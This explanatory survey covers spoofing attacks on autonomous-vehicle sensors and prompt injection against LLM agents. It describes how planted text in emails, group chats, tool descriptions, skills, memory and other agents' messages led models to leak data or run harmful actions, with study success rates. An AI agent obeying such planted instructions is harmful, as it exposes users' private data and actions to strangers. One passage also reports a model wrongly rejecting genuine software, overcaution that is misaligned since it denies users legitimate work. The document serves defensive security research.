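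Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that fingerprinting has a physical limit. A more complex pattern needs more pulses and therefore more laser power, which could injure people's eyes. Using the available power for authentication also shortens the LiDAR's detection range. They tested a new object-hiding attack on three commercial LiDARs, and it erased over 96% of the points in the targeted area on all of them, even with fingerprinting. A fingerprint also cannot prove that the light travelled in a straight line. Glass and wet roads redirect a LiDAR's own pulses, and the sensor can then report an object where there is none.

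Other defences act later or outside the car. Software can check the planner's decisions before they reach the brakes, but this works best against large, lasting errors and may miss subtle ones. Vehicles can also compare their detections with those of nearby vehicles. This would expose a ghost object that only one of them detects, provided that the others send accurate data and the connection works, but it also gives each car another input channel that could be attacked.

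### Where fusion fails

A second sensor helps most if an attacker has to fool it separately, but a single physical object can be in view of all the sensors at once. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed an object that both the camera and the LiDAR failed to detect. Khan and colleagues describe a later study in which specially made objects affected camera, LiDAR and radar together and got past the checks between them. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that sends false signals to a camera and a LiDAR. These attacks take more skill than fooling a single sensor, but when they succeed, the agreement between sensors makes the false result more credible.

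Other attacks need to alter only one sensor's data because that sensor dominates the fused result. Engineers at Duke University described an undetected attack that made nearby objects seem closer or further away than they were. Butcher (2022), in *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems*, reported it as the first of its kind against industry-standard sensors. The attack altered only the LiDAR data. A camera can confirm that a car is in a certain direction but is much less accurate at measuring distance, so the false LiDAR distance did not conflict with the image.

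Something similar can happen with position. In the invented example above, the satellite reading had 1% of the weight because the LiDAR was so accurate. On a road with few landmarks, the LiDAR estimate might be accurate only to within 2 metres, so the satellite reading would get 80% of the weight and the same forged position would move the vehicle's combined position estimate by 8 metres. A filter that rejects sudden jumps would catch this error if it appeared all at once, but might miss it if it grew slowly.

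In 2020, researchers showed that an attack called FusionRipper could use such moments to make a car with fused localization drift off the road. They told 29 companies developing or testing autonomous vehicles, of which 17 began investigating and one had started on a fix (Synced, 2021). *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a new attack on fused localization. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) explains why such filters can miss a careful attacker. If the false route matches the car's real movements and the road network, the satellite data agree with the other readings. The study therefore compares the manoeuvre implied by the satellite data, such as a turn, with what the camera and vehicle sensors record. An attacker often has to know the car's location, route and destination, which rules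 out many casual attempts.

An error in a car's estimated position also affects more than an error about one object. *The Ghost Navigator* emphasises that perception, planning and control all depend on localization. A car uses its estimated position to place everything it detects on a map, so if that position is a metre out, every other vehicle on the map is a metre out too. Comparing the camera with the LiDAR will not reveal the error, because it shifts both sets of detections by the same amount.

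False LiDAR signals can also cause position errors. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used them to disturb a robot's position estimate while the robot travelled a long distance, which they describe as the first real-world demonstration of its kind. If a vehicle uses the same LiDAR to detect obstacles and to locate itself, false signals through that single input channel can affect braking through either function.

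The FusionRipper researchers advised companies to keep safety drivers in their test cars. A driver sees the road directly, so removing the driver removes a check that does not depend on the car's sensors and that forged satellite signals cannot affect. The usefulness of this check depends on how much time the driver has to react. At 60 km/h a car covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, so a driver who was not already watching the road would probably react too late to an obstacle the car had missed 20 metres ahead. The driver has more time if the car is drifting slowly towards the edge of its lane.

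### Laboratory, closed track and open road

Most of the evidence comes from simulators and recorded datasets. In a dataset test, researchers alter a recording and check what the software detects in it. This shows that an error is possible, but the car cannot react because the recording continues unchanged whatever the software decides. Simulators let the car react, but only with simulated sensors and traffic.

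Until recently, physical tests of LiDAR attacks on moving vehicles had reached at most 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues attacked the LiDAR of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h and hid an object with a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was 20 metres away, its braking distance. In a separate test, they attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV and hit a mock car.

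That crash happened under much gentler conditions than those on a real road. Sato and colleagues ran the removal test at night on a private road, with a licensed driver, and at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. The results show that a LiDAR can stop detecting an object at city speeds and that a vehicle controlled by driving software can hit an object it no longer detects, but no single test showed both. It is plausible that the two could combine to cause a crash at 60 km/h, but this assumes that nothing else on a commercial vehicle, such as a camera or a separate emergency brake, would intervene.

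In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) also ran outdoor tests on an experimental vehicle with Autoware. False LiDAR objects passed through perception into planning and caused emergency braking. The tests showed that the ghost vehicle described in the survey can produce a physical effect, though they used a research vehicle under controlled conditions.

Tests on commercial cars have produced much weaker effects. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tests published attacks that use altered signs on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The average success rate was 6.67%, against 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Two combinations did work, so the low average understates the risk for the affected models.

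Much of the difference seems to come from memory. Once these systems recognise a sign, they keep it in memory for a while, even if the camera loses sight of it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore hide it for the car's whole approach, because a single correct reading defeats the attack. The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to register a fake sign, because one false reading might be enough. Tracking similarly retains ghost vehicles for a while after the sensors stop detecting them. The tests covered only sign recognition, so they don't show that commercial cars resist false LiDAR or satellite signals equally well.

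Outside research, the clearest cases involve satellite positioning. Thieves on American highways have used false GPS positions to steal millions of dollars' worth of cargo bound for data centres, according to RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF) campaigns for backups to GPS, so it has an interest in publicising such cases, but the thefts show that criminals can already forge positions for profit. *No direction home* (Combs, 2026) describes a surge in problems with satellite navigation that puts public safety at risk. Much of this is jamming, which drowns out the real signal and leaves a receiver with no position. A car can respond to jamming by relying on its other sensors or stopping, but it may not detect a convincing false position.

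None of these cases involves anyone steering a driverless car. Cargo trackers may rely only on satellite signals, whereas a self-driving car compares them with several other sources. Still, RNTF reports in *ESA study* (2026) that a European Space Agency study found trust and resilience in positioning to be among the biggest gaps for automated driving.

Crash records cannot establish how well cars resist attack. Companies reported 617 crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, according to Khan and colleagues. Such figures help show how these vehicles cope with rain, roadworks and other drivers, but they show very little about spoofing, because hardly anyone on those roads was trying it. A fleet could halve its crash rate by getting better at ordinary driving and still be just as easy to fool.

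## Instructions hidden in web pages and tool results

An attacker may only need to write something that a software agent will read, whereas giving a car's LiDAR a false signal takes equipment and a place near the road. Researchers have tested such text attacks on dozens of models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Much of that range comes from which model they chose, where they put the text and what they counted as a success. Few of them have varied how much an agent reads or does while keeping everything else the same, so there is less evidence about autonomy itself than the number of studies suggests.

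### How planted text enters the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent who else is coming to a networking event. The model searches the calendar, reads the entry and chooses what to do next. It should answer the question, but if a stranger wrote the invitation, the entry may also contain a request to email someone, and the model may do that instead. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) got a small open model to send an unauthorised email in this situation.

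The model can make this mistake because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Markers show where the system's instructions, the user's request and each tool result begin. But as Hofer and colleagues point out, nothing in the model's architecture keeps these parts separate, so it processes a sentence in a calendar entry the same way as a sentence from its user.

The markers do seem to have some effect. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can use its owner's files, email and chat accounts, with five different models. When they posted the attacker's request in a group chat that included the agent, the attack succeeded in all 15 cases with every model. The sender needed neither the owner's approval nor any earlier contact with the agent. OpenClaw marked messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, but marked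 emails and web pages as tool results. The wrong marker probably explains the attack's success, though the group messages were also worded differently from the other attacks.

Perez and Ribeiro showed in 2022 that people could override a model's instructions by typing new ones. Greshake and colleagues defined the indirect version in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, as Rashidi (2026) notes in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*. With indirect injection, anyone whose text an agent might read is a possible attacker, as well as the people using it.

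### Who can write to each input channel

An agent's input channels differ in who can write to them, how long planted text survives and what it can lead to.

| Input channel | Who can write to it | How long planted text can last | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish, comment or advertise | Until the page changes | Every agent that reads the page |
| Email, chats and documents | Anyone with the address, group members, people who share files | Until someone deletes it | The owner's private data, and often the ability to send it |
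| Tool results | Anyone whose words end up in the tool's data | As long as the record exists | Whatever the user who runs the query may access |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer, or someone who has compromised the tool | As long as the tool stays installed | Any task, even one that doesn't need the tool |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saves | Across sessions, until someone removes it | Later tasks unrelated to the original text |
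| Messages from other agents | Anyone who can influence one of the agents | As long as the agents pass it on | Powers that the first agent lacks |

More people can write to the web than to any other channel, but an attacker has to get the agent to visit the right page and usually doesn't know what its user has asked for. The attacker doesn't always need to own a website. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in attacking agents, where some scenarios put the planted text in adverts and sidebars. The web channel in LivePI was a tutorial-style post on a public code-sharing site. Of the 50 attacks through this channel, 10 worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none worked on the other four models.

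Zhao and colleagues used the same ten styles of attack and the same five goals for web posts, emails and files, so these three channels are fairly comparable. Attacks by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks through a to-do file on the agent's own machine succeeded in half of the cases with GLM-5, about a third with GPT-5.3-Codex and none with Claude Opus 4.6. Instructions may look more natural in a to-do file than in a tutorial. But an attacker would first have to get the file onto the machine, and the researchers assumed this had already happened.

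Even a trustworthy tool can return text written by strangers. A bank's records include payment references written by whoever sent the money, and a company's database may hold complaints that customers typed into a web form. An attacker who can't read the database may still be able to plant instructions in it, which take effect when an employee with more access asks the agent a question and the results include the attacker's entry.

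Coding agents also download software that other people wrote. In LivePI, attacks using links to attacker-controlled code repositories succeeded in all four cases against four of the models, and in two of the four against Claude Opus 4.6. The harmful behaviour was in the code itself, so the agent only had to install or run it, which a careless programmer might also do. Four cases are too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

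An agent chooses tools by reading descriptions that the tools' developers write. Many agents get tools from other companies through MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, programs that offer tools in a standard format. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes how a malicious server can look legitimate to the agent while hiding instructions in these descriptions that make the agent leak data. The software usually loads the descriptions before the model picks a tool, so the hidden instructions can influence the agent even if it never uses the malicious tool. But the attacker must first get someone to install the tool, which is harder than sending an email.

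Skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks, have a similar weakness. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 110 test tasks built from real malicious skills in public collections, and 59 of those skills originally came from ClawHub, a public registry. A poisoned skill may also do its advertised job properly, giving the owner little reason to suspect it.

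A document that an agent retrieves during a routine search can corrupt the agent's stored memory and, according to the survey, influence an unrelated session weeks later. The survey also cites MINJA, an attack that injected false memories with 98.2% success even though the attacker could only send the agent queries. The rate of actual harm would be lower, because the agent still has to retrieve the false memory and act on it.

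Li and colleagues have 104 tasks that begin at this later stage, when the agent's memory already contains a harmful rule linked to an ordinary-sounding phrase. The rule takes effect only when the user's request includes that phrase. In tests of twelve models, agents often failed to recognise attacks through stored memory and poisoned skills. The tasks measure how agents respond to a corrupted memory, but not how easily an attacker could corrupt it. None of the benchmarks in the survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tested attacks that carry over from one session to another.

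When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested a setup that many companies use, in which a central agent, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to specialised agents. One specialist could search a staff database and another could send emails. The attacker could write to a public table but not read the private one, which held social security numbers. When a user with full access asked a harmless question, the database agent read the planted text, looked up the private numbers and told the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. Neither specialist could have done this alone. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the attack succeeded about once in every 4 to 9 queries, but Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked the numbers.

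Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attack less well when Naik and colleagues paired it with a weaker model. With Claude as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the specialists, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had rephrased the attacker's request in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude, the more cautious model, never received the suspicious original. A check on one agent may therefore miss a malicious request that another agent has already reworded.

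### How often the attacks work

Hofer and colleagues automated the search for effective attacks. They used AgentDojo, a test environment with a simulated office, bank, travel service and chat workspace, and selected 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. They counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's action, for example if the email was in the outbox afterwards. In their best method, one language model wrote the planted text, another scored the agent's response, and the first revised its most promising attempts. The resulting attacks succeeded in 45.2% of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in 4.7% against GPT-5.

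Those figures are for text designed to work on many tasks, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. They come from single runs. Over four separate attempts, at least one attack on GPT-5 worked for 30% of the pairs. None of the attacks on it worked on the travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of the search.

The success rate also depended on which model wrote the attacks. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 wrote them, but only 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini did. A low rate in a study can therefore mean either that the agent is hard to fool or that the attacks were weak.

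Small open models did much worse in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine of them on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 cases per model. The four kinds of attack differed more in how the planted text was worded and disguised than in the input channel. Attacks hijacked the most resistant model, Qwen3-14B, in 82% of cases and three others in every case. The models completed only 25% to 62.5% of their users' own tasks, so several followed attackers' instructions more often than they completed users' tasks.

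The hijacked models also usually took the attacker's action almost immediately after reading the planted text. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, expressed clear resistance in only about 6% of the cases where it went on to obey. A user who only watches such an agent would have little time to step in.

The public competition collected many more attacks than either of these studies. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools through text (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Models with higher scores on a difficult science test were only slightly more resistant, and Dziemian and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation.

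Attackers who keep trying are more likely to succeed than these rates suggest. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts. Successful text was also often reusable. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them also worked on each of the other models. One group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This reusability matters most for public channels such as web pages, where an attacker can plant one text that many different agents will read.

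The competition's models are no longer the latest. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers held five further rounds between January and August 2026. Newer models can be harder to fool. In a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The competition and Hofer and colleagues counted success differently, so these figures don't show that human attackers are less effective than automated ones. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and met the requirement for its reply in about half of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Hofer and colleagues required only the action, so by their definition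 the rate would have been close to 16%.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those submitted.

Even studies that look closely matched can report very different hijack rates. Hofer and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both tested Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Zhu and colleagues reported a hijack rate of 96%. Hofer and colleagues got about 20% by just stating the attacker's goal, and their optimised attacks reached only about 67% even in the chat workspace, where this model was most vulnerable. Zhu and colleagues changed parts of the original test and used different attacks, but it is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

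None of these rates is a forecast for real use. Participants in the competition could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would often have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But even a low rate can lead to a leak quickly. In an example from Naik and colleagues, 100 people at a company each ask the agent one question a day. If the planted text succeeds once in 500 queries, the company can expect a leak within about five days.

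### Changing the agent while keeping the model

A direct test of how autonomy affects the attack surface would keep the model, tasks and attacks the same while adding tools, inputs or unsupervised steps one at a time. Nobody seems to have published a complete test of this kind, but three studies each cover part of it.

LivePI provides the closest evidence on inputs because it tests attacks on the same agent and model through different channels. With Claude Opus 4.6, 18 of the 169 attacks succeeded. Attacks through group chats and code repositories succeeded 17 times out of 19, while those through emails, files and web posts succeeded once in 150. For this model, access to web posts and local files widened the attack surface but added no exposure that the test could detect, while access to group chats added a great deal. GPT-5.3-Codex also resisted every web post, but it followed the instructions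 in a third of the planted files.

Even if attacks through web posts and files really succeeded 1% of the time, a test of 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of producing no successes. Zhao and colleagues attacked one channel at a time and left the agent's other access unchanged, so they did not test whether adding a channel makes an attack through an existing one easier.

In one comparison, Naik and colleagues added two specialist agents, one for writing reports and one for managing a calendar, while keeping the model, the planted text and the attacker's goal the same. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack became very slightly easier. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it became harder on all three databases, falling from about one success in every 14 to 20 queries to about one in every 33 to 46. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini leaked nothing with or without the added agents. The specialists gave the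 system more powers, but they gave the attacker nowhere new to plant text and nothing useful for stealing the data, which may be why the attack did not generally become easier.

In another comparison, an orchestrator stood between the user and the database agent, and the attacker tried to get private data copied into the public table. Adding the orchestrator made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini more vulnerable and Gemini 2.5 Flash somewhat less vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack without the orchestrator but occasionally failed with it. The effect of adding an agent therefore depended on the model, and testing the database agent alone did not reliably predict how vulnerable the larger system would be.

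Rashidi varied how many turns the agent could take, using GPT-4o-mini and 20 short tasks. With planted text in the first tool result, the attack succeeded 12 times out of 20 with a limit of three turns, 12 with five, and 13 with seven. This doesn't show that long runs are safe, because the agent rarely used the extra turns. The tasks needed at most three tools, and the agent usually stopped as soon as it had an answer.

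The position of the planted text made a larger difference. Attacks in the second tool result succeeded 4 times out of 20, and attacks in the third succeeded twice, mainly because the agent often finished before it got that far. With the text in the second result, 13 of the 20 runs ended before the agent reached it, and the agent obeyed in 4 of the remaining 7. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed, partly because it often answered without using any tools. The samples are small, but the results suggest that how much an agent reads matters more than how many steps it is allowed to take.

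### Attacks on commercial agents

Researchers have also reported attacks on agents that companies had already released. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Naik and colleagues recount that within days, a security researcher hijacked it and made it run harmful commands and download suspicious files. Attackers could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, with only an email. Zhu and colleagues cite it as a case in which carefully written messages could get past the system's safeguards and make it silently send out sensitive files. Such reports show that attacks can work outside test environments, but they don't show how often criminals try them.

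A disclosure from July 2026 bears more directly on human approval, which none of the three studies with a fixed model varied. As Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security*, the security firm Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The attack used a forged click instead of planted text, and Claude for Chrome did not check whether the click came from its user, much as OpenClaw treated any group member's message as its owner's. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, and as critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the agent read the data silently. The entry point was the same in both modes, so the higher rating reflects the user's lost chance to notice and refuse.

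## Whether an added input helps the attacker or the defender

Each added input gives attackers something else to corrupt, but may also help the agent notice that another input is false. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many inputs an attacker has to corrupt to cause harm and whether one attack can corrupt several at once.

### The arithmetic of combining inputs

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has three inputs and an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each one. Assume these chances are independent, so success with one input doesn't change the chance of success with another.

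If one compromised input is enough to cause harm, the attacker fails only when all three attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.9³ = 72.9%, so the attacker succeeds 27.1% of the time. A fourth input raises the success rate to 34.4%.

If the agent follows the majority, the attacker has to compromise at least two of the three inputs. The chance of compromising exactly two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance of compromising all three is 0.1³ = 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. With a single input, the attacker's chance of success would be 10%, so the extra inputs help the defender a lot here.

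Neither calculation holds if the inputs share a flaw. If one trick has a 10% chance of fooling all of them and otherwise fools none, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time, however many inputs there are.

| What the attacker has to compromise | Three inputs | Four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any one input | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Any two inputs | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Every input, separately | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One flaw that all inputs share | 10% | 10% |

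In the "any two" row, a fourth input raises the attacker's chance of success because it adds a target while the attacker still needs only two. Adding inputs keeps helping the defender only if the number the attacker must compromise also grows. If the attacker must compromise three of five inputs, the chance of success falls to 0.9%.

Even an unlikely shared flaw can undo much of this benefit. If the three-input majority system also has a 2% chance of facing an attack that works on all three inputs at once, its total risk rises from 2.8% to about 4.7%.

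The same rule for combining inputs can protect against one attack and make another easier. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of a car's three sensors, independently of the others. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker has only a 0.1% chance of hiding a real obstacle, because all three sensors must miss it. But the attacker has a 27.1% chance of making the car brake for no reason, because one false report is enough. If the car brakes only when all three sensors report an obstacle, the two probabilities swap.

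### Why vehicle sensors can outvote an attacker

Vehicle sensors can come close to the two-out-of-three case because they measure the same physical scene. If a van has stopped 40 metres ahead, the camera, LiDAR and radar should all detect something there, so a false reading from one conflicts with the other two.

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out how much overlap this requires. They modelled a machine whose state, such as its position and speed, changes by known linear rules. An attacker controls up to q of its sensors, always the same ones, and can make them report anything. Fawzi and colleagues proved that software can recover the true state if and only if any two different states would produce different readings in more than 2q sensors.

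Suppose the attacker controls one sensor and only two sensors measure the distance to the van. One reports 40 metres and the other 80. The software cannot tell which reading is false, because it would receive the same data whether the van was at 40 metres or at 80. A third distance sensor would let it tell.

A sensor counts towards the total only if it would register the relevant difference. A car might have five kinds of sensor but only two that measure distance well, and adding a microphone would not help it locate the van. But the theorem also counts readings taken over time, so a sensor that measures only position can help reveal a false speed. The model leaves out measurement noise, so real sensors would need some margin.

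Having enough sensors doesn't help if the software combines them badly. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested neural networks that each combined three inputs. In standard designs, an attack on any one input could outweigh the two unaltered inputs, and under attack a three-input network did not reliably outperform a network with one input. These networks were much closer to the 27.1% case, where compromising one input is enough, than to the 2.8% case, where the attacker must compromise at least two.

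Yang and colleagues then added a component that compares the three inputs and estimates which one, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The network gives more weight to a version of its calculation that leaves out the suspect input. In a test of detecting cars, pedestrians and cyclists, this improved performance under attack by 19.7% to 48.2% over earlier methods, without reducing performance on unaltered data. The gain was only 1.6% to 6.7% in judging a speaker's sentiment from video, sound and words, perhaps because a person's face and words can conflict even without an attack. The network had the same inputs before and after the change, so the improvement came from how it combined them. However, the attacks were on recorded data and altered only one input at a time.

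More recent driving software has a similar weakness. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs that combine a camera with radar, using recordings from real roads. Moderate tampering with the camera images severely damaged both object detection and distance estimates. Tampering with the radar data had much less effect, especially on object detection. The programs rely mostly on the camera and often discard radar readings that disagree with it. A car with such software therefore behaves rather like one with only a camera, since accurate radar data cannot make up for a bad image.

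Zhou and colleagues recommend that software estimate how reliable each sensor is and give less weight to unreliable ones. But they point out that a disagreement between camera and radar doesn't always reveal which is wrong, as with the van at 40 or 80 metres. One possible tiebreaker, which they have not tested, is to predict the current scene from the previous few moments and check which sensor disagrees with the prediction.

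A vehicle's sensors can also share a flaw. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that in 2021 Cao and colleagues presented specially made objects to a camera and a LiDAR together, and the objects evaded every fusion-based detector tested. Khan and colleagues demonstrated another combined attack in simulation, using false infrared and LiDAR signals. Such attacks don't have to beat each sensor separately, so the 2.8% figure is the defender's best case for three sensors with these odds.

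### Why emails and web pages usually cannot

A text agent's inputs mostly contain different information. An email gives the time of a meeting, a web page lists the trains and a spreadsheet holds the travel budget. If the web page has the wrong train times, the agent can't detect the error from the email or the spreadsheet. Like a car with one sensor, the agent has nothing to check a fact against when it appears in only one input.

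Planted instructions are even harder to outvote, because an instruction isn't a factual claim that accurate inputs could contradict. An agent may read forty-nine harmless web pages and still obey an instruction planted in the fiftieth. Text agents therefore usually fall in the "any one input" row of the table.

The chance of compromise is rarely equal across inputs. If the chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, the attacker's overall chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, and the most vulnerable input has the largest effect on the result. Three inputs with a 1% chance each and a fourth with a 50% chance give 51.5%, barely more than the fourth alone. Similarly, in LivePI, nearly all the successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 came through group chats and code repositories. Closing one vulnerable input may therefore reduce the risk more than removing several well-defended ones.

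The number of inputs also matters. An assistant that reads 400 messages overnight, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying an attack that works, has a 33% chance of being hijacked. This assumes the messages are independent. If many of them contain nearly the same planted text, an agent that resists one will probably resist the others, and the chance would be lower.

### When a text agent can check its sources

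Some facts appear in many places. An agent looking up the world's highest mountain can compare ten web pages, and in principle nine accurate pages should outweigh a false one.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence built on this principle. Normally a model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one malicious passage can affect how it treats the rest. The defence splits the passages into small groups and has the model answer the question separately from each group. In one version, it then counts how many answers contain each keyword and writes a final answer using only the common ones. A malicious passage can corrupt its own group's answer but not the others.

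The defence cut attack success from over 90% to about 10% on three older models. It worked against planted instructions as well as false facts, because a hijacked group still gets only one vote. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could also prove that no malicious passage would change the result. On one set of questions about recent news, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack, and for 38% its answer was guaranteed to stay correct whatever a single malicious passage contained.

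Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare combinations of passages instead of separate answers. If two of ten passages are malicious, most of the possible pairs (28 of 45) contain neither of them. The system converts each combination into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the combinations, and takes its answer from the centre. On one dataset, with a fifth of the retrieved passages poisoned, it reduced attack success to 1% and answered 71% of questions correctly. Tan and colleagues designed it mainly to counter false facts, not planted instructions.

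Both methods need a question with one answer that many passages share. They would not help an agent decide whether to obey an email, because no other email answers the same question. Xiang and colleagues also note that the task is hopeless unless honest passages that help answer the question outnumber malicious ones.

Without such a system, research agents often fail to choose the majority answer even when there is one. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer, but no single record states it. GPT-5.4 answered 81.7% of the questions correctly. After the researchers added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer, it answered 15.7% correctly.

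With the false document present, the agent usually stopped searching once it had an easy answer. In one set of 100 runs, it found at least one truthful record every time, but it ran an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and collected a complete set of records for only 16 questions instead of 45. It could weigh the evidence when it had all of it, answering 91 out of 100 questions correctly when the researchers gave it every record directly along with the false document.

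Telling the agent in general terms to verify its evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, but they were written for this particular trap. The test is also hard, because the lie is stated outright while the agent has to piece together the truth. Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the right answer raised the score to 63 without any special instructions.

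Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, came close to directly testing the "any one input" case. They placed misleading documents among the search results of agents that write long research reports. One document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average, and further documents added little. Yet five models with web search, three of which also ran the agents, had each judged every document misleading when asked to check it. Those three could therefore detect the falsehoods, but often didn't check for them while writing a report.

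If an agent does count sources, an attacker can exploit that by writing several. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether false pages could get 13 models to recommend an attacker's product or service. Across the models, a single page posing as an authority worked 14.2% of the time, three pages that seemed to come from independent sources worked 24.8%, and three that cited one another worked 37.2%. Repeating the same source added nothing. Many of the models seemed to give weight to independent agreement, but they couldn't tell that one person had written all three pages.

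Only three of the ten search results in these tests were the attacker's pages. But honest pages about, say, tax software rarely all recommend the same product, so the attacker's three may stand out because they agree. The researchers also assumed that the attacker's pages had already reached the top of the results, which takes some effort in practice.

The fake consensus never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked 72.7% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash. However, Claude's caution also led it to reject genuine software. In a separate test about installing add-ons for agents, it rejected the real OpenClaw software in 8 out of 10 cases when there was no attack.

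Some topics have very few honest sources. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four popular chatbots in April 2025 with questions about false claims spread by a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Only 5% of 416 answers repeated the claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported 33% a month earlier, but the paper criticised it for withholding its full set of questions and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. In the paper's own test, the chatbots cited the network almost only when asked about obscure details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The study is small and the chatbots have since been replaced, but an attacker who can choose the topic would benefit from picking one with few honest sources.

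### Signs that vision-language models obeyed

A vehicle with only one sensor can't check its readings against those of other sensors. If it also reads text, an attacker can try to instruct it as well as deceive it. Some experimental robots use vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models would follow misleading instructions on signs in the camera's view.

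The signs changed the model's decision in up to 95.5% of tests of aerial tracking, in which a drone looks for a particular car. The figures were 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for choosing where a drone should land. These tests used no real vehicles. The drone images came from simulators, and the driving images were real street photographs with digitally added signs. The 95.5% is the highest result reported for tracking. In the main comparison of the two models tested, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, the figure was about 92% for both. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* still quotes an earlier landing figure of 68.1%.

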